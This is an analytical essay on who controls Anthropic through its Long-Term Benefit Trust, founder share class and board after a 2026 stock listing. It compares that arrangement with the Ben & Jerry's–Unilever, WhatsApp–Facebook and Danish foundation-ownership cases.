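### The directors

The Trust used its power to elect directors more slowly than it acquired it.

| Date | Event | Seats the Trust could fill | Directors it had chosen |
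| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 | Planned date of its first election passes | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | The Trust's last planned increase takes effect | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | At least 3 | 2 or 3 |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4, by Anthropic's count |
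| 22 May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 4 of 7 | 3 |

Kreps is a software executive, Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in Donald Trump's first White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. This was more than a year before the May 2027 deadline, so Anthropic kept its promise as worded. But the Trust had been entitled to a majority since November 2024 and went about 17 months without appointing a director to at least one of its seats. Anthropic has not explained this delay or why the first election came so late.

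It isn't entirely clear who the four directors were. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust. Loops assigns Liddell to the Trust by elimination, because common stockholders elect two directors under the September certificate and the two Amodeis fit those seats. The business ethics professor Kingston at first agreed, but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the Trust's directors. This view has some support, because both Amodeis were on the board when the older rules let common stockholders elect only one of the five directors. If Kingston is right, the majority that Anthropic announced in April included one of the founders whom the Trust was supposed to check.

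The majority of directors chosen by the Trust lasted 38 days. Kreps stepped down in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders. If they split evenly, the certificate gives the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break the tie unless he has a conflict of interest. He would presumably have one in a vote on his own dismissal, but three votes out of six would still not be enough to dismiss him.

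The trustees could have ended this arrangement by electing a director. They may have been looking for an unusually good candidate, and it is hard to quickly find directors for a company preparing a huge share listing. It is still odd that a body whose main power is to fill four seats left one empty for months at such an important time.

### The trustees

The Trust has also had trouble keeping its own seats full.

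| Date | Joined | Left | Trustees afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano, Zach Robinson | | 5 |
| December 2023 | | Matheny | 4 |
| April 2024 | | Christiano | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine | | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Bahl, Robinson | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke | | 4 |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar | 3 |
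| October 2026 | Chris Stubbs | | 4 |

The Trust seems to have had five trustees only in its first few months. For more than a year after Christiano left, it had three. If trustees decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen most of Anthropic's board during that time.

Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Christiano, who ran a research group on AI alignment, knew the most about the dangers of advanced AI. Shah and Bahl ran global health and development charities. Later trustees come from other fields. Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Cuéllar was a justice of California's supreme court, Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

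The criticism that the trustees lack AI expertise seems fair, though it can be overstated. Trustees choose directors and do not evaluate AI models, and they can ask Anthropic for resources to get expert advice. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense and technology. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. But Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that expertise matters most when managers and overseers disagree. A trustee who cannot judge a technical argument for releasing an AI model will have to rely on someone who can, and many of those people work for Anthropic.

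Cuéllar's move raises a different problem. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment as a trustee on 21 January and said he planned to return to Stanford University that summer. In August he instead became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. During his roughly seven months as a trustee, he was one of only three people responsible for the Trust's choice of directors. One of those directors, Narasimhan, would supervise the managers Cuéllar then joined.

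There is no evidence that Cuéllar wanted the job when he was a trustee, and his Stanford plans suggest he did not when he joined. Anthropic may have got to know him and thought he would be useful. But the Trust's independence depends on its members having nothing to gain from pleasing the company. A senior job at Anthropic could be worth far more than most people earn in public life, so a rule against owning shares does not remove the temptation to please the company if a trustee can leave and be hired the next month. A waiting period of a year or two would help, but Anthropic's public descriptions of the Trust do not appear to mention one.

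### Whether the Trust has changed a decision

The Trust's only publicly known decisions are its appointments. In January 2026 Shah credited the departing trustees with helping to build the Trust and appoint Kreps and Hastings. Anthropic says the trustees advise its leaders on AI's risks and benefits, but no public account seems to describe the trustees delaying a model, rewriting a policy or persuading managers to drop a plan.

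*The Filing*, a post by thesythesis.ai, reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had dropped its safety policy's binding commitment to pause development under certain conditions. The trustees might have supported the change because a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on, or they might have opposed it and lost, or obtained something in return. The post also reports that the Trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. This would be a useful power, but there is no public sign that the Trust has used it.

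The lack of known examples is weak evidence that the Trust lacks influence, because private advice leaves few traces even when managers follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an influential Trust had a 50% chance of leaving a public trace within three years, and that a Trust without influence had a 5% chance of appearing to leave one. Someone who started at even odds and saw no trace should then lower the probability that the Trust is influential to about 34%. If an influential Trust had only a 20% chance of leaving a trace, the probability would fall only to about 46%.

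The second figure may be closer to the truth. Zico Kolter described his committee's two requests to delay OpenAI's models only because he was testifying in Musk's lawsuit, and Anthropic's trustees haven't had to testify in a comparable trial. Managers may also have avoided plans they expected the trustees to dislike. But both explanations could also be true of an idle Trust, so they aren't evidence in its favor.

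The appointments are better evidence, because the trustees did make them and outsiders can judge the results. They chose experienced executives, none of whom is known mainly for work on AI safety. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a strictly regulated industry, which is relevant experience for deciding when a risky product is ready. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, he and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026. The trustees seem to have wanted people who could run a large company responsibly. That is sensible, but a backer can learn little from it about whether these directors would stop a release the founders wanted.

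Each year, the trustees could publish how often they asked Anthropic for information, how often it refused, and whether they formally objected to anything. This would answer part of the question without revealing any secrets.

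## Who controls Anthropic after its 2026 share listing

Anthropic filed for a share listing on 26 October 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The new shareholders can vote, which FTX could not do as an investor in 2022, but their votes decide very little.

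### Five classes of shares

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, sets out who holds each class and what it carries:

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
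| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders hold their single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. They keep their voting majority no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. That majority applies to almost everything shareholders vote on, including the three board seats that the Trust doesn't fill.

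Before the listing, common stockholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares elected an investor, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. The founders can now normally fill all three seats, so outside investors have lost the one they controlled. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked shareholders to approve the special share, so the investors presumably agreed to this change. Jaan Tallinn and the other first-round investors used to have a small say over changes to the Trust through their preferred shares. Preferred shares usually become ordinary shares at a listing, so they have probably lost that say too.

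Four founders who agree can decide how to cast the Class F votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes split the same way as the Class A votes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give public shareholders control of the three seats, at least until it ended.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Giving away shares normally means losing their votes, but Lichtenberg calculates that an Anthropic founder could give away 98% and keep the same say over the Class F share. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Dario Amodei also controls some of the donated votes because he has irrevocable rights to vote the shares of two charities.

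This has some merit, because a founder who has given away most of his shares gains less from a risky release, and it would be perverse to punish him for giving them away by taking his vote. But a founder who keeps 20% of his shares still has about $4 billion in Anthropic, so the pledge doesn't make him as disinterested as the trustees are supposed to be.

### Whether the trust agreement is public

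The filing came with 33 exhibits, and Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" among them. Anthropic therefore appears to have published the trust agreement for the first time, about three years after it set up the Trust. This makes Zach Stein-Perlman's complaint about the secrecy of the override much weaker. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, such as chip prices and revenue targets, but Rijo doesn't report that it did the same to the trust agreement.

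Publication makes a quiet breach harder, though it gives the trustees no new powers. Employees and journalists can compare what the company does with a written clause. Nobody outside Google and DeepMind could do that with the contract that supposedly put DeepMind's AGI under an ethics board.

### The designated director

The Trust can apparently appoint and remove only three of its four directors on its own. If the trustees want to fill the fourth, "designated" seat, or remove the person in it without showing a cause such as misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse. If it does, employees decide the matter by voting their Class E shares.

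Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts a "controlled company", and KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of its board. The Trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can contest the Trust's choice.

A check of this sort isn't unreasonable, because without it two trustees might be able to replace most of the board whenever the Trust is down to three members. Trustees can be foolish, and a government or a rich investor could try to win them over. The committee can't decide the matter itself. The employees who decide it are not founders, and most are not large investors. But the Trust needs four of the seven votes to control the board, and the check applies to the fourth, so the Trust can't be sure of having control.

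### An attempt to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready, the trustees believe it is too dangerous to release, and the founders want to go ahead. All seven board seats are filled. The trustees don't trust any of their current directors to stop the release, so they try to change the board.

1. They replace three of their four directors with people they expect to oppose the release. Neither the committee nor the employees can prevent this. There are now three votes for stopping.
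2. The founders control the other three seats through the Class F share, and those directors support the release. The count is three against three.
3. The designated director has the seventh vote. If it turns out that she has doubts about the model too, the trustees leave her where she is and win by four to three.
4. If she favors the release, the trustees try to remove her. The nominating committee refuses, and the employees vote.
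5. If the employees side with management, she stays and the release goes ahead by four to three. If they side with the trustees, she leaves. The trustees then need a successor, and the committee can refuse that person as well, so they may have to win over the employees twice.

Between her departure and the successor's arrival, the board has six members, split evenly over the release. Under the certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, Amodei would break this tie in favor of the release. Otherwise the motion would fail, because a Delaware board acts by majority.

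| Designated director's seat | To stop | To release | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder opposes the release | 4 | 3 | The board stops it |
| Holder favors the release | 3 | 4 | It goes ahead |
| Empty, chief executive breaks ties | 3 | 3 and the casting vote | It goes ahead |
| Empty, no tie-break | 3 | 3 | A motion to stop it fails |

The last row depends on which side needs the board to pass a motion. If managers needed the board's approval, a tied vote would go against them and they would have to wait. But no explicit rule seems to require that approval, so the trustees' directors would probably have to propose the motion, and a tie would suit management.

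The example overstates the trustees' power in one respect, because they have to find three new directors and perhaps win a ballot. That could take weeks, while managers might release a model in days. But one of the founders' three directors might also have doubts, and the trustees would then not need the designated director, so the example also understates their power. The same vote count applies if they want to dismiss the chief executive.

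The trustees should therefore take the most care over the designated seat when nothing is in dispute. Whoever holds it when a dispute starts will probably still hold it at the end, unless the employees firmly support the trustees. A candidate with a record of stopping things would be more valuable to the Trust in that seat than in any of its other three, but would also be the most likely to be refused.

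The trustees can't avoid all this by giving orders, because their role excludes managing the company day to day and setting its strategy. That limit seems sensible, since trustees who meet occasionally would manage an AI company badly. But management could also use it against them. If the trustees dismissed three directors over a single model, management might complain that they were setting strategy indirectly.

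### After most of the founders have left

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to Founder LLC for 90 days, so five would have to leave first. If a majority of founders under the agreement means a majority of current members, two people could eventually control 50.1% of the general vote.

Once the share has gone, Class A holders will presumably elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. KSL reports that Anthropic plans to slow this process by dividing the board into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer of the shares has to wait through several elections to take control of the board. Delaware law normally lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. This rule would badly weaken the Trust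 if it applied to the Trust's own directors, but a company's charter can override it, and Anthropic's may well do so.

The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust would then be the strongest body at the company. Anthropic also planned for the loss of that share. If someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Anthropic said such plans were meant to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

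Mowshowitz agrees that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but that could take decades. Under the 2023 design, the Trust's power was supposed to grow along with the danger. Now it reaches full power only after five founders have left. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's view that much of the risk lies in the next few years would have to assume that the founders will still be in charge during those years.

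### Protection from investors

Many readers of the filing saw the control arrangement as a defense against pressure from the stock market. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a draft in which Anthropic wrote that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who can't replace the board can't force the company to rush out a model before a bad quarter ends. Anthropic may need this protection soon. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars.

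Founder control is now common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed slightly. The figures don't prove that the structure helps, because strong founders may choose it when they already expect to do well. But they may help explain why investors paid more than the expected price for shares with so little say, and why a safety-minded backer shouldn't read that price as approval of the mission.

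Protecting Anthropic from investors also concentrates power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could shield long-term research, but says a small group's judgments on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. OpenAI's founders refused Musk a majority in 2017 partly because they didn't want one person to control AGI. Anthropic has divided its majority among seven people, which is better. But they left OpenAI together over much the same disagreement, and two are siblings, so they are less likely to check one another than seven strangers would be.

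### Whether the founders and employees can overrule the Trust

Based on the filing, Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

"Overrule" seems slightly too strong for the designated seat alone. Management and the employees can refuse the trustees' candidate or keep a director whom the trustees want to remove, but the rule doesn't let them install their own candidate. They can only block change, which was all that management needed in the example above. The trustees are in a stronger position if four directors who already agree with them are on the board when the dispute begins, because the founders and employees then have no obvious way to remove any of them.

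He also found only a brief mention of existential risk in what Anthropic told investors about safety. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. By his account, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI faster, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow development only together with the rest of the industry.

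A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company's managers think is right, because lawyers write it to prevent lawsuits from disappointed shareholders. It still matters here because if Anthropic's managers believe they will lose the race unless they move quickly, they will have a sincere argument against almost any delay, which they can make to employees as well as to the board.

### Independence and the wording of the duty

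When it appointed Ben Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors. Kevin Frazier doubted the wisdom of relying so heavily on the trustees' character. His concern is more serious since the listing, because the trustees may now have to campaign openly against management for the employees' support. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, and a trustee who hopes to work there one day will be reluctant to campaign against its management.

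The directors' legal duty gives the trustees only limited help. In its filing, Anthropic defines its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A director could cite the word "responsible" to oppose a release, or support the release by arguing that the purpose is to develop advanced AI, that the safeguards are adequate, and that a less careful rival would otherwise develop it first. The Delaware ruling of July 2026 would probably protect a director who took either position after becoming properly informed. Anthropic's directors may also consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions, whereas OpenAI's directors may not.

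The listing makes the duty easier to enforce. With Anthropic worth around $1.4 trillion at the offer price, the listing cut the stake shareholders need to sue over its public benefit from about $28 billion to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. Such suits could become one of the experiment's less predictable parts. Shareholders who want faster releases can sue with the same stake, and Anthropic's directors can't argue in response that their duty on safety was to the mission alone.

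### Suppliers without votes

Amazon and Google can't vote their Class N shares, which normally turn into voting Class A shares only if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either, but it got its way in 2023 because it had the computers and could hire OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic's suppliers have some of the same leverage. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's money also depends on milestones. Broadcom has agreed to cover up to $42 billion of rent for chips in exchange for notes at 9% interest. It also bought about $1 billion of shares at the listing, according to Zinner. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. With the $117 billion from the share sale, Anthropic would have had about $250 billion, less than a third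 of those commitments.

With that much money in the bank, a board could afford to hold back one model for a few weeks. If it held back the company's best models for a year, the company might miss the targets that release further funding while still owing rent. The directors, whoever had chosen them, would know this when they voted. Anthropic is at least in a better position than OpenAI was in 2023, because it has several large suppliers and none has as much power over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI.

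### The employees' vote and the OpenAI letter

OpenAI's employees had no formal say when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and the board learned what they thought only afterwards, when they threatened to resign. At Anthropic, a dispute over the designated director would reveal the employees' opinion before the board changed. Trustees who lost the vote would be weaker, but the company would still be intact.

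A ballot also reduces the pressure on employees to side with their colleagues. Rosie Campbell signed the OpenAI letter largely because she expected her colleagues to leave. An Anthropic employee in her position could vote for the trustees and keep her job whichever side won.

Anthropic's employees have a financial reason to oppose a board that blocks an important model. They can now look up the company's share price every day, and they would expect it to fall after such a decision. Because one vote among thousands rarely decides the result, some may feel free to vote their conscience. But they hear from their managers every day and rarely from the trustees, and most of them chose to work for the founders. Rijo reports that employees who leave for a competitor lose their Class E shares. This keeps rivals' staff out of the vote, but it also excludes anyone who has gone to another laboratory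 because of doubts about Anthropic.

The employees could also still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. If the trustees won by 55% to 45%, the losing side might include the researchers Anthropic most needed to keep, and a competitor could immediately offer them all jobs. A clear majority for the trustees would make a mass departure less likely, because everyone would know that most colleagues meant to stay. To win that majority, the trustees would have to explain to employees in some detail why the release was dangerous. OpenAI's directors never gave their staff such an explanation, and Anthropic's trustees might also find it difficult if the evidence were secret or came from a few worried people inside the company.

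## Similar promises in companies outside AI

Some founders in other industries sold their businesses on the condition that they or their allies would keep some influence over them. Others gave the business to a foundation, a nonprofit with no owners, which then held most of the votes. Two of the best-known promises made in such sales have failed, while some foundations have controlled their companies for more than a century.

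### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on political causes. In April 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to buy it for $326 million (Unilever, 2000). Neither founder favored the sale, but shareholders were pressing them to take an offer almost 25% above the market price, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000).

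The founders of Ben & Jerry's got an unusual contract from Unilever. Cohen (2022) gave a court a copy in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, so outsiders can read its exact terms, which they can't do with Google's agreement about DeepMind's ethics board. The contract created an 11-member board: seven independent directors who would choose their own successors, the chief executive, two directors named by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, and one named by Unilever. Unilever owned all the shares and so formally elected everyone, but it promised to elect each group's nominees and not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

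| Decision | Who had the last word |
| --- | --- |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, recipes, marketing and use of the trademark | The board could block the chief executive to protect the brand's integrity |
| Hiring, paying and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting some of the directors |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it could not agree with the board |
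| Finance, operations and everything else | Unilever |

The veto over products and marketing was a good kind of control right because the board could use it before the company acted. But the chief executive, who was best placed to warn the board about a plan, depended on Unilever for the job.

Unilever's contract with Ben & Jerry's let two directors, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together, enforce clauses about staff, the company's presence in Vermont and a $5 million venture fund. Directors could also sue over appointments and removals. The contract named nobody who could sue over the board's power to protect the social mission and the brand. Food Online (2000) described these rights too broadly when it reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement.

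### Twenty good years

For about two decades this gap hardly mattered. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's lawsuit against the owners, credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and keeping out genetically modified ones. The foundation, a charity that the company funds, received more than $68 million over 24 years. It has an obvious interest in praising the board, but Greenfield gave a similar account when he left the company in 2025. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Fortune (2025), that the brand had spoken out freely for more than 20 years under Unilever, largely because of the merger agreement.

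The trouble began when one of the Ben & Jerry's board's decisions became expensive for Unilever, the company's owner. In May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever replied that it had "always recognised" the board's right to take such decisions, according to the *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc* (2022). The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, then sued over the loss of his business, and a group of investors sued Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave Zinger the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names without the board's consent.

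The board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's appointees voting against it (Fortune, 2022). Unilever had already completed the deal by August, when a judge refused to block it, according to Legal Insurrection's *Court Denies Ben & Jerry's Request to Stop Unilever's Already-Consummated Sale*. The two sides settled in December. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay for donations to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers.

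The settlement lasted less than two years. Fortune (2024) reports that the board sued again in November 2024, saying that Unilever had stopped it four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board. The charity's brief adds that the head of Unilever's ice cream business told Dave Stever, then chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, "You need to fix your board", and that Unilever moved to replace him in March 2025. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, Unilever used its power over the chief executive to get around directors it had promised not to remove.

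### After the split from Unilever

Ronald Soiefer, once Unilever's chief counsel, described the Ben & Jerry's board as permanent and said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum adopted new rules for the board, including a nine-year limit that counted the years directors had already served. By late January, six of the eight directors were gone, and the remaining two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reports Magnum's position that the directors became "ineligible" and that the contract allowed its changes. The former directors say this amounted to removing them.

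On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the charity could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that he saw a tension between the board's authority and the limits on its right to sue, but that the contract gave a complete list of the board's powers, which did not include suing. The former directors can still pursue claims about unpaid settlement money and the new eligibility rules.

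This result closely follows the contract's list of who can sue. The directors can contest their removal because the contract gave them that right, but they have lost their claims about censorship, for which it named nobody who could sue. Ben & Jerry's could in theory sue for itself, but its owner controls it, and the judge dropped it from the case at Magnum's request. If DeepMind alone could enforce its agreement with Google, its founders would have had the same problem.

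Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signaled that it would replace the charity. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*) that Magnum had added the directors improperly, while a company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The charity says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls this a "mischaracterization" (Brady 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*). In July, Magnum had said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity (Harvey 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

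The charity's income was always vulnerable. The contract required donations of at least $1.1 million a year, rising with prices and sales, for ten years. After that, the company had to keep donating only while the charity's work remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever", and the charity's trustees were not supposed to disparage the company. The two sides disagree about what this clause means, but a charity that depends on its opponent's money may close before a judge can decide a long lawsuit.

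Magnum also has a reasonable argument, since an owner can object when a subsidiary's board takes political positions that hurt the owner's other businesses. Ben & Jerry's still campaigns, for instance on support for refugees in Britain. Brady reports that its sales grew 9% in the first nine months of 2026, so customers don't seem to have punished it. The social mission may well continue, but people whom Magnum accepts will now decide what it requires.

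### WhatsApp and Facebook

In February 2014, a few weeks after Google bought DeepMind, Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp co-founder Jan Koum wrote on the company's blog that "nothing" would change for users and that WhatsApp would remain independent. He also joined Facebook's board, but Mark Zuckerberg held most of the shareholder votes. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve advertising.

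Acton left in 2017 and told Forbes a year later that the founders' contract let them collect all their shares immediately if Facebook started making money from WhatsApp without their consent. When he tried to use the clause, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring the idea. He gave up about $850 million instead of fighting. "I sold my users' privacy to a larger benefit," he said. David Marcus, a Facebook executive, replied that Zuckerberg had given the founders unusual freedom and had supported encrypting users' messages.

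If Acton had won, Facebook would have had to pay him, but it could still have gone ahead with the advertising. A clause like this makes breaking a promise more expensive, which may be enough to deter a buyer who expects to gain little by breaking it. But Facebook had already paid $19 billion, and a few hundred million more was unlikely to change its plans.

### How a foundation controls a company

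In Denmark, many large companies, including the drug company Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, have an industrial foundation as their main owner. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) describes these foundations as independent nonprofits whose most important goal is usually to preserve a business. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) explains that they have no members or owners, that nobody can dissolve them, and that they often control more than half of a company's votes.

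A foundation can hold most of the votes with a much smaller stake by owning shares that carry extra votes. Suppose its shares have ten votes each, everyone else's have one, and it owns a fraction *f* of all the shares. Its fraction of the votes is then

10 × *f* / (10 × *f* + 1 − *f*)

If a foundation's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the foundation has about 77% of the votes with a quarter of the shares, which is close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's position. It keeps a majority until its stake falls to about 9%, so the company could issue new one-vote shares until it had almost 2.75 times as many shares as before. Carlsberg's foundation made a similar dilution possible in 2007, when it dropped a rule that it must own most of the company's capital but kept the rule that it must hold most of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for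 a large takeover.

The foundation receives dividends, which pay for its staff and grants. The Danish Business Authority, a government body, supervises the foundation, must approve changes to its charter, and can remove board members who neglect their duties. The founder can't take the company back, and the company's managers can't remove the foundation.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has enough votes to change the company's board on its own, and it used that power in the autumn of 2025, when the company was losing ground to competitors in weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted broader changes to the board than the sitting directors would accept. Seven of them stepped down, including the chairman, and the foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as the company's chairman.

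### Survival and performance

Economists once had good reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, since nobody overseeing the managers stood to profit personally. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, tested this with the accounts of Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992. To his surprise, the foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those owned by individuals or by dispersed shareholders.

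Thomsen and colleagues found in their 2018 study that foundations were much more stable owners than others. Foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. These results show that a nonprofit can keep control for decades without ruining the business, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes the OpenAI Foundation will last.

In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Henry Hansmann of Yale Law School and Steen Thomsen also compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, using figures from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better where the foundation kept more distance from their management. The finding concerns profits and is only a correlation, but it counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which almost all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

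The survival figures probably overstate the effect of foundation ownership, because founders tend to give a foundation a company that is already well established. Suppose every company, whoever owns it, has a 30% chance of failing in its first decade and a 10% chance in each later one. A new company then has a 51% chance of lasting 40 years, while one that has already survived its first decade has a 66% chance of lasting another 40. A comparison that ignored age would credit the foundation with the difference. Researchers can compare companies of similar age and size, but they can't see everything a founder knew about the company's prospects.

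The Carlsberg Foundation, an interested party, funds some of the research on this kind of ownership, as it explains in *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. That doesn't make the findings wrong. Thomsen acknowledges in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that the model requires exceptional leadership and robust governance.

A bigger problem for the comparison with AI is that these foundations mostly want their companies to prosper. In Aghion and Tirole's model, α is high because the foundation and the managers want nearly the same thing. Even the Novo Nordisk Foundation's intervention was meant to make the company more competitive. A safety-minded backer would need to know what happens when a foundation tells a company to give up a very profitable product for the public's sake, and the studies contain little evidence about that.

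### What the lasting arrangements had

| | Ben & Jerry's independent board | WhatsApp's founders | A typical Danish industrial foundation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who elects the company's directors | The parent company, bound by a contract | The parent company | The foundation |
| Where its money comes from | The parent company | The parent company | Dividends and investments |
| Who can enforce the terms | The directors, on some clauses | The founders, for their own shares | A government authority |
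| Need for new outside capital | Supplied by the parent | Supplied by the parent | Usually modest |

The power to elect directors probably matters most. Independent directors held a majority of the Ben & Jerry's board, seven of 11 seats, but only because the sole shareholder had promised to elect them. After Magnum changed the rules, they had to ask a court for their seats back. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are in a better position because they hold the shares that elect directors.

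The foundations usually have every advantage in the table and the sellers had almost none, so it is hard to tell how much the other differences matter. The Ben & Jerry's case offers some evidence. A judge let the directors continue their lawsuit where the contract said they could sue over removals, which suggests that naming an enforcer helps. The charity may close while parts of the lawsuit are still pending, so even a good legal claim may be of little use to an organization without its own income.

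The contrast between sales and foundations is also less reliable than it looks in the table. Foundations that lost their companies tend to disappear from the data, and buyers that keep their promises rarely make the news. Both effects make foundations look better compared with promises made in a sale.

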